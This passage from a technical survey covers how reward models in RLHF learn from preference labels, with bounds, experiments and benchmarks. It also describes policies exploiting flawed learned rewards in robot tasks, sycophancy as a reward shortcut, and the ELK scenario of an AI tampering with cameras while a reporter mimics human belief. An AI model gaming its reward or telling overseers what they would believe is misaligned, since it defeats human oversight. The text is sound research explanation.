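When only the policy is restricted, the two-stage method still has the correct scores. The good and dangerous answers have an average score of −2, so the policy mostly gives the cautious answer. DPO has to fit the choice probabilities with a policy that can't distinguish the good answer from the dangerous one. Annotators choose the good answer over the cautious one 73% of the time, and the dangerous answer over the cautious one 0.7% of the time. These average to 37%, which corresponds to a score gap of only −0.54. Averaging probabilities understates how bad the dangerous answer is, because a probability can't fall below zero.

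When only the reward model is restricted, the two-stage method has the same problem and DPO avoids it. Shi and colleagues prove general versions of these results. With unlimited data, the two-stage method is at least as good as DPO if the reward class is adequate, and DPO is at least as good if the policy class is adequate. If both classes are too small, the two methods perform equally well when the classes represent the same scores, but either method can perform better when one class can represent more than the other.

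They also studied online DPO, which collects new comparisons between responses generated by the current policy. When the reward and policy classes are equally restricted, online DPO can outperform both methods because it fits labels on the kinds of responses the policy now generates. When the reward model is adequate but the policy class is restricted, online DPO can't always make up for that restriction.

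Developers rarely use a reward model larger than the policy. InstructGPT, for example, had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is still more likely to be inadequate, because it has a harder function to represent. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy generates its answer one word at a time, so the right probability for the first word depends on the value of everything that could follow it.

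This difference also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ determine the reward for the first word. With $n$ labels, a practical method for finding those $k$ features reduces the reward model's error to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while the DPO policy has an error of at least $d/n$, both up to constants and minor factors. With $d=4{,}096$, $k=10$ and 10,000 labels, these expressions are 0.09 and 0.41. But $d/n$ falls faster as $n$ grows and becomes the smaller of the two after about 200,000 labels. Searching over sets of features takes more computation but reduces the reward model's error to about $k\log d/n$, which stays below $d/n$ for any number of labels.

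Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and treated a second model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. The results agreed with the theory when they restricted only one of the two models, by freezing some of its layers. When they restricted both, a gap remained, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, explicit reward learning did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of labels fell. The models are small and each condition had three training runs, so the experiments illustrate the theory but don't settle which method is better for current systems.

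### How many labels does a reward model need?

For linear rewards, the usual starting point is a bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023). Apart from a term for regularisation, its error grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a version with explicit constants. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, $\theta^*$ the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the learned ones. Without regularisation, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

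$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat\theta\cdot x_i-\theta^*\cdot x_i\big)^2}\;\le\;\frac1\zeta\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the typical error in the score gaps on the training comparisons. $\zeta$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the gaps that the class allows. If gaps can't exceed 2, $\zeta$ is about 0.105, but if they can reach 6, it is about 0.0025 and the bound is over 40 times larger. When annotators almost always agree, their labels provide little evidence of whether the gap is 5 or 6.

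For a head on 4,096 frozen features, with gaps of at most 2, the formula requires about 1.6 million labels to guarantee a typical error of 0.5 with 95% probability. Such heads can rank responses usefully after far fewer labels, so the formula is more useful for showing what affects the error than for predicting its size.

A small error on the training comparisons doesn't guarantee accurate weights, because accuracy also depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}$. This eigenvalue is the smallest mean squared score gap that any unit weight vector produces on the comparisons, and the comparisons are least informative about the weights along that vector. In the accuracy-and-length example, the vector gives accuracy and length equal and opposite weights. It produces no gap in the 80% of pairs where the more accurate response is longer, and the eigenvalue is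 0.4. If the more accurate response were always longer, the eigenvalue would be 0. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 would then fit the labels equally well, however many labels there were.

Neural networks are harder to analyse because their scores do not depend linearly on their parameters. According to Chen and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues' earlier bound for the nonlinear case contains a term that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. Chen and colleagues' bound removes this term, so the error in the parameters goes to zero as $n$ grows. It also avoids the usual measures of the class's complexity, which are hard to calculate for a network.

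The new bound still depends on the number of parameters and assumes that the class contains the true reward. It also requires the smallest eigenvalue of a similar matrix, built from the derivatives of each score gap with respect to the parameters, to be positive. Each labeled comparison raises the rank of this matrix by at most one, so the eigenvalue is zero whenever there are more parameters than labels. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a reward model with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 labels.

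Chen and colleagues used the eigenvalue to decide which comparisons to label next. They tested this on a simulated running robot, using a reward network with 84 parameters and labels generated from the known reward. After 100 initial labels, the model ranked 73% of pairs correctly. Collecting 50 more trajectories at random raised this to 77%, while choosing them to increase the eigenvalue raised it to 96%. The gain is large, but the network was tiny, and the method requires a lot of computation when there are many parameters.

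### Margin and connectivity

Developers usually care less about accurate parameters than about ranking new responses correctly. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that govern ranking accuracy, one of which is a pair's margin, the gap between its target scores. If the margin is 1 and the learned gap is wrong by less than 1, the order is still right, so larger margins allow larger errors.

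Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. For two candidate functions $f$ and $g$ in the class $\mathcal H$, let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the gaps they assign to a pair. In the version for a chosen test distribution,

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

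When this quantity is low, two candidates can look almost the same in training but differ greatly on the test. For linear rewards, it is closely related to the smallest eigenvalue above.

Adding functions to the class can lower connectivity but never raise it, because the infimum in the formula is then taken over more pairs. If the more accurate response is always longer in training, a class that uses only length has positive connectivity, because the data determine its single weight. Adding accuracy to the class reduces connectivity to zero for a test in which the two features vary separately, so the data can't identify the right function even though the larger class contains it.

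For any threshold $k > 0$, the model can misrank a pair only if the pair's margin is below $k$ or the model's error in the gap is at least $k$. By Markov's inequality, the error reaches $k$ on at most a share $\mathbb E[\text{error}^2]/k^2$ of pairs, and Pukdee and colleagues bound the mean squared error by a complexity term divided by $\lambda$. If the mean squared error is 0.04, for example, the error reaches 1 on at most 4% of pairs. If 90% of test pairs also have a margin of at least 1, the model ranks at least 86% of pairs correctly. With the same mean squared error, the bound guarantees nothing if no margin is above 0.2.

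They also measured both quantities on real preference data. For each of four data sets, they used 10,000 pairs to train a linear head on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all the heads on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following prompts, after a strong reward model had relabelled the test pairs.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test ($\times10^{-4}$) | Test accuracy |
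|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP led to better accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two data sets with many safety comparisons. Its margins were smaller than theirs, but its connectivity was much higher. UltraFeedback had larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity, and led to the best accuracy. These results fit the theory, although PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having the lowest connectivity. With only four data sets, other explanations are possible. The sets also differ in who labelled them and by what standard, so some of the errors may reflect a different target rather than poor coverage.

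### The trade-off in best-of-N data

When developers create pairs by best-of-$N$ sampling, their choice of $N$ affects both properties. A larger $N$ widens the margins because good responses win more often in a larger batch. But the winners come from a narrower range, so the data contain fewer comparisons among the other responses. The table shows both effects for the earlier example of three equally likely responses, with winner and loser drawn from separate batches.

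| $N$ | Score gap between best and middle, random loser | Comparisons between middle and worst, random loser | Comparisons that include the middle response, worst-of-$N$ loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 22% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 10% | 32% |
| 8 | 3.21 | 2% | 7% |

When the loser is chosen at random, nearly every comparison includes the best response once $N$ is large. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* describes the result as a star, with the best response at the centre and the others connected only through it. When the loser is the worst of $N$, almost all the data compare the best response with the worst, so the labels provide very little information about a response ranked between them.

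The paper's theorem for random losers gives a lower bound on connectivity that shrinks exponentially with $N$. The upper bound also contains a term that does not shrink, so connectivity need not fall to zero. This makes sense for a star, where every response still has some link to the centre.

The accuracy bound suggests using a large $N$ when labels are scarce, because wide margins tolerate large estimation errors. When labels are plentiful, the errors are small and coverage matters more. In simulations with a known reward, a larger $N$ was better for small data sets, but with 8,192 or more labels, $N=2$ did at least as well as larger values. With 131,072 labels, $N=2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$.

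On UltraFeedback prompts, a larger $N$ again helped when labels were few. A model trained on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, using a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses. With more data, a smaller $N$ became as accurate as a larger one but never more accurate, so these experiments on real text show diminishing returns from a large $N$ but no harm.

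The gap between two responses also grows when the language model writes more responses of intermediate quality, so developers can widen particular gaps by changing what it writes. In a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, the researchers kept $N=4$ and changed the mix of candidates. Including more low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

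## Which of the functions that fit the labels does training choose?

When the more accurate response in every labelled pair is also the longer one, the labels don't determine how much weight to give accuracy and how much to give length, but training still returns a single reward model. With a large neural network, there are far more functions to choose from, because the network can represent a vast number that rank every labelled pair the same way but rank other responses differently. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these functions rather than another. In a reward model, this bias comes from the network's starting weights, the way it computes a score, and the training procedure.

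*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows with a short counting argument that every learner needs such a bias. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. For any unseen input, the same number of these functions, $k^{n-m-1}$, give each possible output. With 20 pairs of responses and error-free labels on 12 of them, 256 functions fit. On each unlabelled pair, 128 of these functions favour one response and 128 favour the other, so a learner that treats all 256 alike can only guess. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems.

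Choosing a small hypothesis class doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to choose which one. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The data show that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function $f(x)=x$ fits, and so does a cubic that sends 0 to 9. Class size doesn't justify preferring the straight line. There are 361 lines and 130,321 cubics, but only 361 of those cubics share this one's two leading coefficients, and the data give no reason to prefer the lines to that smaller class of cubics.

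The theorem gives all functions equal weight, but real problems are not spread evenly over all functions, so a bias can be very useful. A reward model's bias helps if it favours the intended reward.

### How gradient descent divides the credit

For a linear scoring head on fixed features, we can calculate which function training picks. Let $x$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. One step of gradient descent on the logistic loss changes the weights $w$ by

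$$\Delta w=\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot x)\big)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step is a multiple of the feature difference, so a feature that differs more between the two responses gains more weight.

Suppose annotators choose the more accurate response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2, and the more accurate response is always longer. If accuracy and length each differ by 1 and their weights start at zero, both weights grow at the same rate and stop at 1. If length differs by 3 instead, its weight grows three times as fast, and training stops at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for length, so length accounts for 1.8 of the 2 points. On a new pair in which the more accurate response is shorter by the same amount, the gap is $0.2-1.8=-1.6$. The model predicts that annotators choose the more accurate response 17% of the time, although they would still choose it 88% of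 the time.

The error in this example comes from the scale of the features. The labels are sound, and the hypothesis class contains the right function. In a real reward model, the scale depends on how the network represents text internally, which it mostly learns before it is trained on any preference labels.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

The early controlled evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied causal confusion, which means learning a feature that merely goes along with the preferences instead of the one that produces them. They used tasks with a known true reward, so they could generate labels from it and later check the result. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and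 in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

The researchers made trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour. They trained small neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each task, which is the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the data were less varied than that many independent comparisons would be. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

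| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned reward of the policy trained on it | Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

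In every task, the reward model gave a higher score to the policy that failed more often, so the failures came from the learned reward rather than from a weak search for a good policy.

To reconstruct the Feeding error, let $x$ be the spoon's position in front of the mouth, with negative values behind the head. The reward should fall with the distance $|x|$. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where $|x|$ and $x$ are the same, and the network learned to reward low values of $x$. It therefore assigns a higher reward to moving the spoon 20 centimetres behind the head than to feeding the patient.

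In Reacher, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data, and the network gave it a small positive weight. This hardly affected the held-out comparisons, because speeds in the data were moderate. But the policy could spin the arm so fast that the speed term outweighed everything else, even with its small weight. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, yet it gave its highest scores to a folded arm that spun.

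Tien and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. Removing irrelevant inputs from Reacher, such as joint angles and speeds, improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the network had misused a relevant one. Enlarging the network did not reliably help either. Random errors in the labels made the policies much worse, even where held-out accuracy stayed as high as with error-free labels. In theory, such errors average out with enough labels, but with limited data they can make a spurious feature look useful.

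Itch Scratching shows that having the right information in the input may not be enough. A successful scratch requires touching the right spot, moving from the previous point of contact and limiting force, all at once. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to identify a successful scratch, but it still failed after the researchers added data, enlarged the network, used error-free labels and removed the irrelevant inputs. Adding one input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred drastically improved performance.

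These networks were small and started from random weights, and nothing kept the policies close to a reference policy. When the researchers added a penalty for leaving the training distribution, the results got worse because the policy also exploited errors in the estimated penalty. Language reward models start from a pretrained network that represents a great deal about text, so they may have less trouble with complex features, but they can still learn the wrong features.

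### Length, tone and agreement

Language reward models are often suspected of rewarding length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat all three as shortcuts, meaning features that correlate with the chosen response in the training data but are not what the designers want to reward. Earlier remedies mostly dealt with one shortcut at a time, usually length. Ye et al.'s method, PRISM (unrelated to the conversation data set of that name), handles several together.

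Developers using PRISM first measure the suspected shortcuts in every response. A program counts characters and computes the share of distinct words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. Let $\Phi_j(a)$ be the measurement of shortcut $j$ in response $a$. For a chosen response $a$ and a rejected response $b$, the method computes a similarity

$$K(a,b)=\sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Phi_j(a)-\Phi_j(b))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right),$$

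where the $\alpha_j$ are positive weights that add up to 1 and $\omega_j$ sets how close two measurements must be to count as similar. The similarity is 1 if the two responses match on every shortcut and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The training loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)-\lambda_1K(a,b)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2,$$

averaged over the data, with the correlations calculated within each batch of examples.

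The first term pushes the model towards a larger score gap when the responses have similar shortcut features. Length or tone cannot explain the label on such pairs, so the model has to fit the label using other features. The effect is modest, since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, and at a score gap of 1 the term enlarges the training step by about 7% at most. The second term penalises any correlation between the rewards and a shortcut, whichever pair it comes from.

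In a test with the same base model, the scores of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model correlated strongly with response length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy. With PRISM, all three correlations were close to zero. PRISM was only slightly more accurate than the best rival on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (87.8% against 87.0%), and on the more difficult RM-Bench (71.0% against 70.1%). On the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, it was right only 46.9% of the time, worse than guessing and behind five of the twelve rivals. Removing the average correlation with a shortcut evidently does not stop the shortcut from causing errors in individual cases.

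The right reward can also correlate with length. If accurate answers tend to be longer, a reward that depended only on accuracy would correlate with length, and PRISM would penalise it. The features measured in the experiments included helpfulness, which most designers would want to reward. The method replaces part of the network's inductive bias with the developers' opinion about which features should not affect the reward.

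Another approach is to build a model of how people judge into the network. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, assume that people first decide from the prompt how much each objective matters, such as safety or helpfulness, and then look at features of the response, such as coherence. Their model infers both and combines them into a score. They report better results than existing methods. They also prove a bound on the share of misranked pairs, which they take as support for the design. However, the bound includes a penalty summed over all training examples. If each example contributes 0.5, the bound exceeds the training error by about 50 percentage points however many examples there are, so it gives the design little support.

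### What the pretrained model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model, and that starting point can determine how it scores answers when the preference labels provide little information. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gives a complete ranking of one-token answers without sampling.

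The researchers compared the rankings using lists of words that psychologists associate with two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. In 27 negative versions, about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

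The preference data do not account for this difference. One developer trained two reward models on the same data, and the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" while the Llama-based one gave its highest to variants of "Freedom". The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, with identical data and settings. On a data set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps and then stayed roughly constant. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the gap shrank as their number increased from 13,000 to 106,000. The researchers estimate that it took about 100,000 comparisons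 to offset the difference between the two base models.

Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between them and the others remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their training method was designed to preserve each base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's values as well.

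These results fit the earlier calculation. Most preference data sets contain few comparisons between "love" and "freedom", so a network can fit the labels without changing how it ranks them. But most of the evidence concerns single tokens, and the researchers did not train policies to see whether the difference carries over into longer answers. Their own reward models used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so training the whole network might remove more of the inherited ranking.

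### A scoring layer or the policy's own probabilities

Two reward models can start from the same network, use the same labels and loss, and still generalise differently. An explicit reward model has a separate scoring head with weights $u$, which computes the score $u\cdot h(q,a)$ from the network's internal summary $h(q,a)$ of the prompt and response. An implicit reward model computes its score from the policy's probabilities. In direct preference optimisation, for example, the score is $\tau\log\big(\pi(a\mid q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\big)$. Several groups had found that implicit reward models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

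Razin and colleagues disprove one suggested explanation, that an implicit model has a harder task because raising a correct answer's reward also makes the model more likely to write that answer. For many problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking one. But they prove that an implicit model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\tau}$. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, this factor is about 148. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy can check answers perfectly and still find a correct one less than once in a billion attempts.

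They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a closed route that visits each point in a network once. Such routes are believed to be hard to find but are easy to check. On new puzzles, an implicit reward model told right routes from wrong ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it could not generate a single correct route.

The real difference lies in how a training step affects responses outside the data. With the internal summaries held fixed, a step on a chosen response $a$ and a rejected response $b$ changes the explicit reward of another response $c$ in proportion to

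$$h(q,c)\cdot\big(h(q,a)-h(q,b)\big).$$

If the network represents $c$ as similar to $a$, the reward of $c$ rises, even if they share no words. An implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses share.

The simplest case has one-word answers. Suppose the policy says "Yes" and "Sure" with probability 30% each, and "No" and "Nope" with probability 20% each, and annotators prefer "Yes" to "No". With fixed summaries, training changes only the two labelled words' scores inside the network. If it raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1, the probabilities become 59% for "Yes", 22% for "Sure", 5% for "No" and 14% for "Nope". The log probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by 0.33, so their implicit rewards are still equal and the model has learned no preference between them. An explicit model would rank "Sure" above "Nope" if its internal summaries place each word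 near its synonym.

Razin and colleagues prove this result for one-token responses and fixed summaries. With longer responses, an implicit model can be less accurate than random guessing, because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place. In an experiment with four small language models, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

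The researchers wrote those responses by hand to expose the effect. In a more realistic test, they trained both kinds of model on general chat data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and updating the whole network. Explicit models were usually more accurate on the original test responses and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, implicit models did as well or better. Explicit models are therefore better at recognising a familiar meaning when the wording changes, but not necessarily at judging unfamiliar subjects. Their advantage also depends on the pretrained summaries, which may group responses by something other than what the designers care about.

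### Which features a network finds first

These calculations take the features as given, whereas a network trained in full also has to find them. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a case simple enough to solve. An input $x$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed coordinates, and its reward depends only on its position along one hidden direction $\theta$:

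$$r^*(x)=\psi(\theta\cdot x).$$

The learner fits a network with one hidden layer to noisy scores rather than comparisons. Each hidden unit responds to its own direction, which starts out random. To represent the reward, some of these directions have to turn towards $\theta$.

Let $m$ be the overlap between a unit's direction and $\theta$, where 1 means that they coincide. When the dimension $d$ is large, a random direction has a small overlap, about $1/\sqrt d$. How fast training increases $m$ depends on $\psi$. We can write $\psi$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, $u$, $u^2-1$, $u^3-3u$, $u^4-6u^2+3$ and so on, which are uncorrelated when $u$ is normally distributed. The component of degree $i$ increases $m$ at a rate proportional to $m^{i-1}$. Since $m$ starts out tiny, most of the early increase comes from the component with the lowest degree present in $\psi$, which is called the information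 exponent.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$, so that $m$ starts near 0.01. If the reward rises steadily with the feature, the exponent is 1 and the rate does not depend on $m$. If medium values are best, as with $\psi(u)=-u^2$, the exponent is 2 and the initial rate is about a hundredth as large. For $\psi(u)=-(u^4-6u^2+3)$, the exponent is 4 and the initial rate is about a millionth of the rate for exponent 1. The network can represent all three rewards, but learning some of them takes far more data.

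Higuchi and colleagues show that giving more weight to high-scoring examples can speed up the search. If each example with score $y$ has weight $e^{y/\tau}$, the learning signal becomes

$$y\,e^{y/\tau}=y+\frac{y^2}{\tau}+\dots$$

Squaring the fourth-degree reward produces a component of degree 2, so the effective exponent drops from 4 to 2. The lowest exponent that any transformation of the scores can achieve is called the generative exponent, and here it is 2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed before the units begin to align falls from about $d^3$ to $\tau^2d$, or from a billion to a thousand when $d=1{,}000$ and $\tau=1$. The theorem requires $\tau$ to stay above a fixed threshold at this stage, because a very low value would concentrate training on a few high-scoring examples before the network had found the right direction.

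Ordinary reward-model training does not weight examples in this way, and real text is not made of independent normal variables. The analysis also has only one relevant direction, so it can't show which of two correlated features a network would rely on. But it suggests why networks learn length, speed and signed distance as shortcuts. Each has a steady upward or downward relation to the labels, which a network learns quickly. The scratching criterion, by contrast, depends on several conditions at once, and each condition alone may say little about the label.

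### What is true or what a person would say

In the hardest case, the shortcut is the annotator's own judgement. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever had happened. The system's internal state may contain the information that the cameras are unreliable, but its predicted video would not reveal it.

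One could train a second component, called a reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People would supply the training answers in situations simple enough for them to judge correctly. At least two reporters would fit all of these answers: a direct translator, which reports what the internal state represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. They differ only when the person would be wrong, and those cases are missing from the training data because nobody could label them correctly. *ARC's first technical report*, which introduces this work by the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

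The same ambiguity arises for a reward model whenever annotators judge correctly, because "this answer is good" and "an annotator would approve of this answer" then predict the same labels. If some labels contain systematic mistakes, only the second fits them all, even though the first is what the model is meant to learn.

One argument that training will choose the direct translator is that it has less to compute. If the system has already computed where the diamond is, the translator only needs to read off the result, while a human simulator has to reconstruct the video and then imitate a person's reasoning about it. A learner that favours short computations should therefore find the translator first. Pretraining might also help if the network already has a clear internal representation of the relevant fact.

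Training might choose the human simulator because translation could require a long, intricate set of rules. A powerful system might not represent the world in terms of diamonds and vaults, so its concepts may be hard to match to ours. Imitating a person might be easier, especially for a network that has learned from a great deal of human writing. If so, a bias towards simplicity or speed selects the simulator.

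The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates how hard it is to change this by adjusting the training objective. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. When the video looks the same, a direct translator's answer still depends on whether the diamond is there, while a person's answer does not. But a human simulator can also vary its answers, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. The answers then change with the state without becoming more truthful. Where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

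Some researchers object that both cases rely too much on which function fits best or is shortest. Gradient descent strengthens computations that already contribute to correct answers, rather than comparing complete reporters and choosing one, so the result depends on what the network contains when training starts. Many other reporters may also fit, including ones whose reading of the internal state matches the training answers only by coincidence.

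Recent experiments on reward models bear on this question only indirectly. The explicit models that Razin and colleagues tested kept their rankings when the wording changed, which shows that training can settle on meaning rather than on particular words. But this test can't distinguish a model that tracks truth from one that tracks human opinion, because both would rank the paraphrases the same way. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from the network they start from, which shows that the starting network can matter for a long time where the labels don't determine the answer. Their finding doesn't show whether the starting network would favor truth or human opinion.

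In the earlier calculation, what a linear head learns depends on how much each feature differs between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the internal summary contains one feature for whether an answer is true and another for whether a person would believe it, and the two always agree in training. If the belief feature differs three times as much as the truth feature, 90% of the head's score gap comes from the belief feature. If the truth feature differs three times as much, 90% comes from the truth feature, and the head still ranks a true answer above a false one when people would believe only the false one.

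## How can one tell what a reward model has learned?

When truth and believability always go together in the training pairs, developers can't tell from the labels which of them a reward model rewards, so they have to test the trained model. They usually start by measuring held-out accuracy. They set aside some of the labelled comparisons before training, then count how often the trained model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose.

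### Held-out accuracy and its ceiling

Held-out accuracy estimates how often the model will agree with new labels from the same annotators on pairs drawn from the same distribution. With 1,000 independent test pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

Comparing a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs with its accuracy on the training pairs helps locate a fault. A model that does much better on the training pairs has learned patterns specific to that sample, and more labels should help. If both accuracies are low and more labels don't raise them, the cause may be the hypothesis class, the optimisation or disagreement among the annotators.

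Disagreement among annotators limits accuracy because no model can predict every individual choice. If annotators choose $a$ over $b$ with probability $\omega$, the best possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of $\omega$ and $1-\omega$. Suppose annotators split 90–10 on half of the pairs and 60–40 on the rest. A model that always predicts the majority choice is right 75% of the time, which is the maximum. Two annotators who label the same pair agree only 67% of the time, so a good model can match annotators' choices more often than annotators match each other's.

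In this example, a model with 70% accuracy is 5 points below the ceiling. It could have misranked half of the 60–40 pairs, where each mistake lowers accuracy on that pair by 20 points, or only one in eight of the 90–10 pairs, where each lowers it by 80. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model made many harmless errors or a few serious ones. It also doesn't reflect the size of the score gaps, which affects how far the policy moves. The logistic loss on held-out pairs does depend on the gaps.

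A wrong target doesn't lower held-out accuracy, because the test labels reflect the same target as the training labels. Where annotators choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, a model that has learned their preference scores 70% and a model with the intended reward function scores 30%. A developer who chooses the more accurate model would therefore choose the one that prefers the wrong answers.

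### Benchmarks with their own right answers

A benchmark can reveal a wrong target if its correct answers come from a better source than the training labels. RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RewardBench combined existing preference data on chat, reasoning and safety, and RM-Bench tests whether reward models notice subtle changes in content and resist differences in style.

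*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. In five of the six domains, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and is marked correct only if the one right response gets the highest score. Random guessing in these domains therefore gets 25%.

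| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | How the researchers established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Solves the problem | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check |
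| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the actual question | The wrong responses answered an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several correct answers | The researchers wrote and checked the items |

The ties domain uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. Otherwise, a policy trained with it might learn to prefer "red" to "green" as strongly as it prefers either to a wrong answer.

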